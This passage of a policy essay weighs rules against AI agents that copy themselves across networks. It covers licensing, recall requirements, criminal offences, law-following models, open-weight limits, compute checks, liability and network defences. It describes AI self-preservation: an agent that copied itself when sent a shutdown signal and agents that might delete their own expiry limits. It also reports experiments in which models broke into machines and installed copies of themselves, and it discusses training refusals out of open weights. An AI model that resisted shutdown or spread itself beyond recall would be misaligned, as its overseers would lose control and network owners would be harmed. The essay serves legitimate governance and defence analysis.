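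Other governments have been less specific. The leaders who signed the call published by the President of the Republic of Finland declared that AI must be "developed and used in line with international law". That covers states' own use of AI, but states interpret international law differently. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the first signatories of the Paris declaration. The declaration commits them to work on dangerous misuse, including in cyberspace, and on loss of control, but doesn't mention replication in either context.

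Xinhua reported in November that the UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and warned that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". Such a treaty would probably not cover an agent that steals documents, because the agent is not lethal.

The United States and China would matter most to any agreement. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Days later, he and Xi Jinping set up a channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up planned for November. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but will find it very difficult to act together because they also value AI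 as a way to compete. A promise not to release self-spreading agents into each other's networks would be a modest start, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

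## Rules that would cover the deliberate launcher

The possible fixes differ mainly in whom they bind. A promise between the United States and China would not restrain criminals or reckless users, and a new criminal offence would do little to restrain governments. Some fixes rewrite the ban so that a launcher can no longer comply just by approving the copying. Others put duties on the launcher, on the companies that supply models and computers, or on the developers who decide how a model behaves.

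### Licensing the person who approves

The smallest change would keep the approval condition but accept approval only from a licensed authorizer. A regulator would decide who gets a licence and could limit it to particular machines and purposes. This is how the EU regulates the release of genetically modified organisms, which also copy themselves. Under a 2001 directive, anyone who wants to release one into the environment must first submit a risk assessment and a monitoring plan and get a national authority's consent.

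None of the main red-line wordings requires a licence, but some institutions already vet people for similar work. The University of Toronto is setting up a process to decide which researchers may see the code for Guan and colleagues' worm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from creating malware, or automated tools that compromise many systems without authorization. Customers whose legitimate security work triggers the company's automatic safeguards can apply to a verification programme for adjusted access.

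A licence rule would forbid the break-in launch and, unless the regulator was careless, the rented-server launch. It would also apply to an engineer who asks an agent to install the agent's own model on a second server. Regulators could exempt copying onto machines the same organisation controls, but the user in the rented-server case can claim to control the machines they rent, so the exemption would have to depend on whether someone tracks the copies and can stop them.

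The rule could make criminals easier to convict even though they will not apply for licences, because prosecutors could rely on the missing licence without proving what the launcher wanted the agent to do. It would not help against a government that licenses its own intelligence service. Requiring a licence from an international body would constrain such a government, but a spying unit is unlikely to request one, since the application would reveal the operation.

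A lawful-purpose test would need no regulator, but it would still allow the rented-server launch and leave the state launch in dispute.

### Forbidding the ability, whoever approves

A ban on the capability to self-replicate would apply whether or not a human approved the copying. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to show that the model cannot set up a working copy of itself, even when told to. *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* proposes a rule of this kind, and a strict examiner would apply the Beijing wording in the same way. In principle, the rule covers all three cases, because nobody would have a model capable of following an order to copy itself.

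But replication may not be a separate skill. Once they had broken in, Palisade's agents took much the same steps as an engineer who deploys a model for a customer. Air and colleagues did not train any model to replicate, and they ran the Qwen models in ordinary, freely available coding harnesses. When a run failed during copying, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the record of the task grew too long for the model to process. Air and colleagues did not attribute these failures to a missing skill.

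Claude Opus 4.5 started the copied model on the target in 26 runs, but the copy answered in only six of them. With Opus 4.6, released three months later, the copy answered in 29 of 34. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained its model to spread another company's weights, so the improvement probably came from greater general skill with servers. A developer might be able to leave documents about dangerous pathogens out of a model's training data without losing much else, but leaving out server administration would badly weaken a coding agent.

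In the Toronto experiments, the model could take over machines but needed special tools to install itself reliably, which suggests that weaker models, at least, can have the first skill without the second. That gap does little to help a capability ban, because the tools made up for what the model lacked. Guan and colleagues argue that evaluators should test a model together with a capable harness, since earlier tests with simple harnesses had led people to dismiss small models. A developer would have to anticipate every harness that a stranger might write after the release.

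Regulators could instead ban only models that can complete a break-in from start to finish. That would still allow server administration, but it would hamper defenders who use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems, and it would not cover an agent that rents its machines. A ban on the whole capability would prohibit many useful coding agents if regulators enforced it literally. It would also not affect weights people have already downloaded.

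### Forbidding launches that nobody can recall

Karl von Wendt suggests that a red line should describe something humans must not do. This leads to a simpler rule, under which nobody could launch an agent that copies itself unless they were able to stop all the copies. The Global Call's termination principle has the same aim but applies to developers. A rule for launchers might require an up-to-date list of copies, a stop command that the launcher has tested, and an expiry time after which every copy shuts down unless the launcher renews it.

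Each copy has to inherit a fixed expiry time, because if every new copy started its own countdown, the line of copies would never end. If the copies double every *d* hours and expire *t* hours after the last renewal, their number can grow by a factor of at most 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> once the launcher loses contact. For a worm that doubles every three days, the rate that Zhou and Freeman think plausible on household devices, a 24-hour limit allows growth of about 26%. For an agent that doubled every hour, the same limit would in theory allow nearly 17 million copies for each original, so the launcher would have to renew much more often.

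Similar rules already exist for machines that are hard to reach. The Radio Regulations, a treaty on the use of radio frequencies, require satellites to carry devices that let operators switch off the satellites' transmissions remotely. Anthropic requires customers who use its models to control dangerous physical equipment to have a qualified person who can stop the equipment at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Anthropic wrote these requirements for physical actions, but the same approach would suit software that copies itself.

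Requiring launchers to be able to recall their agents is the only change to the ban that directly addresses what is wrong with the rented-server launch. The user in that case would break the rule despite approving the launch, meaning well and paying the bills, because they have no means of recall. The rule would also cover a criminal or government unit that releases an agent it cannot stop, but not one that keeps control of its agent. Computer crime law would still apply to a criminal who keeps control, but a government unit that does so might break no rule.

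Legitimate users would have little extra work, since a company normally knows which servers it is paying for. Guan and colleagues already recommend that research on such agents meet minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and kill switches, and that independent reviewers check the containment plan separately from the science.

A stop command may fail, though, and an agent that can edit its own harness might delete the expiry time. The Fudan agent, for example, copied itself when it received a shutdown signal. Putting the limit where the agent cannot change it would solve part of the problem. A user could rent each server for a fixed term and pay from an account with a spending cap that only the user can raise. The hosting company would then switch the copy off when the term or the money ran out, even if the agent had changed its own code. This would not stop copies running on stolen machines.

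### An offence of releasing self-spreading AI

A recall rule needs a penalty, and the most direct one is a criminal offence. Section 502 of California's Penal Code already comes close for older software. It makes it a crime to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer or network, and the definition expressly includes self-replicating viruses and worms. But the definition covers only instructions that work without the permission of the information's owner. The break-in agent would probably qualify, but the rented-server agent would not, for the same reason that it escapes most hacking laws.

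A new offence could avoid this problem by depending on whether an agent's copies can be stopped rather than on whether there was permission. It would apply to anyone who launches an agent that sets up copies of itself on other machines, if that person knows there is a serious risk that nobody will be able to stop the copies and has no good reason for taking that risk. Prosecutors would not have to prove an unauthorised break-in or wait for harm. The offence would need an exception for sealed test networks, or it would stop the research that defenders depend on.

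A clear offence of launching self-spreading AI would be more likely to deter reckless launchers than malicious ones. Many reckless launchers are likely to be hobbyists, researchers or founders of small companies, who often work under their own names and have something to lose. At present a lawyer could truthfully tell them that the launch is probably legal, and a clear offence would change that advice. Malicious launchers already face long prison sentences, and those who are anonymous would likely ignore the new offence as they ignore existing law. The offence would not stop copies already running, and it would not help much when a government is behind the launch, because governments rarely prosecute their own officials for following orders.

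### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could also build agents that refuse to take part. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following AI does what its user wants within the law, but refuses illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out legal ones. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever doing so serves its user. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, traces the idea to the law of agency, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law, whatever their employers want.

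An AI henchman would be a better accomplice than most humans. It would not testify against its user in return for a lighter sentence, and the user could erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from the user, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. That would make the mental element of hacking offences harder still to prove.

A law-following agent would refuse the break-in launch. In the rented-server case, it would probably accept the original order, because renting a server is legal, but it would not turn to hacking when hacking paid better. That restraint matters because criminal law has a gap for users who never intended a break-in. The Institute for Law & AI held a workshop in Cambridge that discussed this problem, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that it may be unjust to hold a user fully responsible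 when an agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent command.

The copies would still spread beyond anyone's control, however lawfully they behaved. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that existing laws may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when humans take them but harmful when AI systems take them at great speed or scale. Renting one more server is an example. A law-following agent would have a reason to refuse only if lawmakers first prohibited launching systems that nobody can call back.

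Requiring agents to obey every law perfectly would be unpopular and might be harmful. Participants in the Cambridge workshop observed that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. They also discussed agents that refuse too much. O'Keefe and colleagues had already accepted that agents should not have to follow every law. For self-spreading AI, a short list of laws would be enough, beginning with those against unauthorised access and damage to computers.

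### How reliably current models refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic already prohibit the break-in launch. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from breaching other people's systems, and Anthropic's policy bans a longer list of hacking activities. Anthropic's standards for all users do not mention self-replication by name, but they forbid getting around other platforms' terms, which would matter if a hosting company banned self-copying agents.

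In Palisade's experiments, models enforced such rules inconsistently. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40 runs, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. The largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124 runs against the first target, none of the 114 against the second, and 327 of 421 against the third.

It is unclear whether the models should have refused more often. Palisade's researchers owned the targets, so the work was lawful, and Anthropic's policy allows security testing with the system owner's permission. A model that sees only text cannot reliably tell an authorised tester from a criminal who claims to be one. Verification programmes handle this better because the company checks customers outside the conversation and can then have the model refuse everyone else.

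Providers also watch for customers who get past a model's refusals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can close accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people who abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. But each company sees only its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

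Law-following design does not restrain someone who runs an altered open-weight model. A model learns to refuse during training, and that behavior is stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. That person also writes the harness and the instructions, and no provider sees the requests, as with the Toronto worm. Law-following design is therefore a good safeguard against careless users and unskilled criminals, but a weak one against capable criminals.

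### Government agents

O'Keefe and colleagues make their firmest recommendation for government AI agents, where lawsuits and prosecutions are weakest. They would require officials to test whether an agent follows the law before giving it a sensitive role. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that the agent must obey the law even when someone instructs it not to. Few participants at the workshop disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

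When a state orders the launch, much depends on which laws the agent follows. If it follows only its own country's law, it will carry out the launch, because the orders are valid there. If it also follows the target country's law, it will refuse almost all foreign spying, and no government with an intelligence service is likely to accept that. International law is a possible compromise, but states disagree about what it forbids online. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be able to reject one.

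AI companies have some influence here as suppliers. OpenAI requires its own review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security or intelligence, and it can limit approval to a particular partner and use. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it considers the safeguards adequate. A government unit that wanted to use a closed model would therefore need a second approval from outside its chain of command, though it could avoid this by using an open-weight model. The countries where the agent might spread have no say in either company's decision.

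### Limits on releasing open weights

Since refusals fail once a capable model is public, governments could control its release. They might require a licence to publish the weights of any model that shows in tests that it can hack and replicate, or make developers wait before publishing them. The US government considered restrictions in 2024, but a report by its National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring risks instead of restricting open weights at that time.

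Controls on release could make future launches through break-ins or on rented servers harder. They would do little to hinder launches by governments, which can train a model, steal one or order a domestic company to supply one. They also would not recall Qwen3.6-27B, which has already copied itself across three borders. In some of Palisade's runs, agents downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. If the site had removed the files, those agents could still have copied them directly.

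Restricting open-weight models would have serious drawbacks. Open weights let researchers study models without a company's permission and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. Hugging Face relied on open-weight models to investigate the OpenAI agents' attack, and the Toronto team needed one to show that the threat was real. The most relevant models come from Chinese developers, so restrictions in the United States or Europe alone would achieve little.

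A delay is easier to defend than a permanent ban. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, and that governments should use the time between their first appearance and their wide availability to prepare. Giving defenders access to a model a few months before everyone else might be worthwhile, but much less so if rivals quickly trained open models on the restricted model's output. OpenAI forbids customers to do this, partly because such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards.

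### Checks by companies that rent out computers

A self-spreading agent needs machines, and the rented-server agent gets all of its machines from companies that could question their customers. In a 2024 paper that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, Lennart Heim and others propose that cloud companies verify customers, keep records and act against those who break the rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models.

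Checking for chains of accounts would be more useful against self-spreading agents than checking identity. A hosting company could look for new accounts that were opened by software, draw on the same cryptocurrency wallet and install the same model within minutes. It could then require a named person to take responsibility for all of them.

Such checks could work without being perfect. Suppose again that the number of copies grows by about 5% a day even though hosting companies remove 5% of them daily. If the companies also blocked half of all new rentals, growth would fall to about zero, and blocking more than half would make the number shrink.

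An honest but reckless user would pass an identity check, but the check would still give the authorities a person to contact and a list of accounts to close. A more serious problem is that an agent could move to companies that don't check identity, so the checks would need support from most large hosting countries. They would also burden small companies and people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents.

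When the agent breaks into machines instead of renting them, checks on customers hardly matter. O'Keefe and colleagues mention chips that would run only certified agents, which could in principle stop an agent on stolen hardware. But Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them large enough to run the worm's model. A rule for new chips would leave those older GPUs in use for years. A government unit could use its own machines, or rent others through a front company.

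### Making someone pay without proof of fault

O'Keefe and colleagues outline duties that lawmakers could impose on people who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent. One would make anyone who deploys an agent that is not law-following strictly liable. They also suggest letting victims recover purely financial losses and imposing civil penalties even when no harm has occurred.

The case for strict liability is strong for launchers. The user in the rented-server case chose to start something that nobody could stop and expected to keep the profits, so it seems fair for the user to bear the losses too. But many launchers could not pay. Lawmakers could require insurance before a launch, but insurers might not make launches much safer. O'Keefe and colleagues report from the workshop that insurance does not seem to have improved security practices in cybersecurity, a similar field.

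Developers have more money, and strict liability would make them consider the harm that strangers might do with their models. But it would also make a developer pay for a criminal's decision, perhaps years after the release. Few companies would publish capable weights on those terms, so the rule might come close to banning open models. A developer could also avoid most of the risk by having no assets in the countries that adopted the rule. Limiting liability to developers who skipped reasonable tests would be fairer, but it would bring back the disputes about fault that strict liability was meant to avoid.

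O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could get around government immunity by letting people sue the US government for harm caused by its lawless AI agents. A foreign victim would still have to prove which country launched the agent.

### Preparing for launches that no rule prevents

Some launches will happen regardless of the law, and defences work the same way whether the launcher is a criminal, a reckless user or a state. The Toronto worm's slow spread would leave some time to respond, but Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as models become faster.

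The worm was easy to notice because it contacted other machines through unusual ports, installed its own login keys and repeatedly used the same stolen passwords. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* says a company with modern security tools would probably have detected it. A criminal's version, built to hide, could be much harder to find. Monitoring for heavy, unexplained GPU use might be more reliable, since a worm that carries its own model has to run it somewhere.

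Guan and colleagues suggest that organisations use AI to find flaws in their own systems and to automate checking the repairs, since this checking often delays installation. The aim is to repair flaws before a worm can use them. Some old equipment cannot be repaired, but its owners can put a filter in front of it that blocks known attacks.

Isolation limits the damage when those measures fail. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks into small segments and making each machine prove its identity whenever it requests access. A copy that took over an office printer could then reach only the few machines the printer must connect to. Large companies can do this, but most households cannot, so makers of home devices would have to provide safer settings.

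Someone also has to remove the copies that get through. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a large network of infected computers, and later used them to uninstall the malware. Emotet's operators had built a new network by that November. The Conficker worm is a more discouraging precedent. In 2009, security companies and internet registries blocked the web addresses the worm was due to contact, which cut most copies off from their operators, but millions of machines remained infected.

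Neither method would work directly against the Toronto design, which has no central server. Its weak point is probably the few machines with suitable GPUs that the other copies rely on. If defenders disconnected all the infected GPU machines at about the same time, the remaining copies could no longer plan attacks, but if they missed even one, the other copies could switch to it. A future worm might also use stolen accounts with AI companies, and those companies could then cut off part of its access to AI models.

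Before such an operation, authorities would have to agree on who may disconnect a stranger's machine, and hosting companies would need a quick way to share the signs of an infection. The Budapest Convention already gives its members a useful start by requiring each to have a contact point available day and night.

In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests that humans may need to release defensive agents onto the internet, like white blood cells. If those agents spread by themselves, they would need the same limits as any other launch, and the worm Welchia is a reason for caution. Network owners can get much of the benefit by running defensive agents on their own networks, where they can switch them off.

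The table shows how far each repair covers the three cases, on the assumption that authorities enforce it.

| Repair | Break-in case | Rented-server case | State case | Cost to legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only from a licensed authorizer | Covered | Covered | Covered only if an outside body issues the licence | Moderate |
| Approval only for a lawful purpose | Covered | Not covered | Depends on whose law applies | Low to moderate |
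| Ban on the capability | Covered for new models | Covered for new models | Covered for new models, if states comply | Very high |
| Ban on launches that nobody can recall | Covered if the criminal cannot stop the copies | Covered | Covered if the unit cannot stop the copies | Low |
| Offence of releasing self-spreading AI | Covered, but adds little to hacking law | Covered | Hardly covered | Low, with an exception for contained research |
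| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Partly; fails with altered open weights | Prevents later crimes, not the spread | Depends on which laws the agent follows | Moderate |
| Limits on releasing open weights | Partly; future models only | Partly; future models only | Hardly covered | High |
| Customer checks by compute providers | Hardly covered | Mostly covered | Hardly covered | Moderate |
| Strict liability for launchers | Compensation only, if the launcher can pay | Covered, if the launcher can pay | Only if the state gives up immunity | Low |
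| Strict liability for developers | Compensation and more careful releases | Compensation and more careful releases | Hardly covered | High |
| Detection, patching, isolation and takedown | Reduces the harm | Only takedown helps, unless copies start hacking | Reduces the harm | Moderate, but useful against all attacks |
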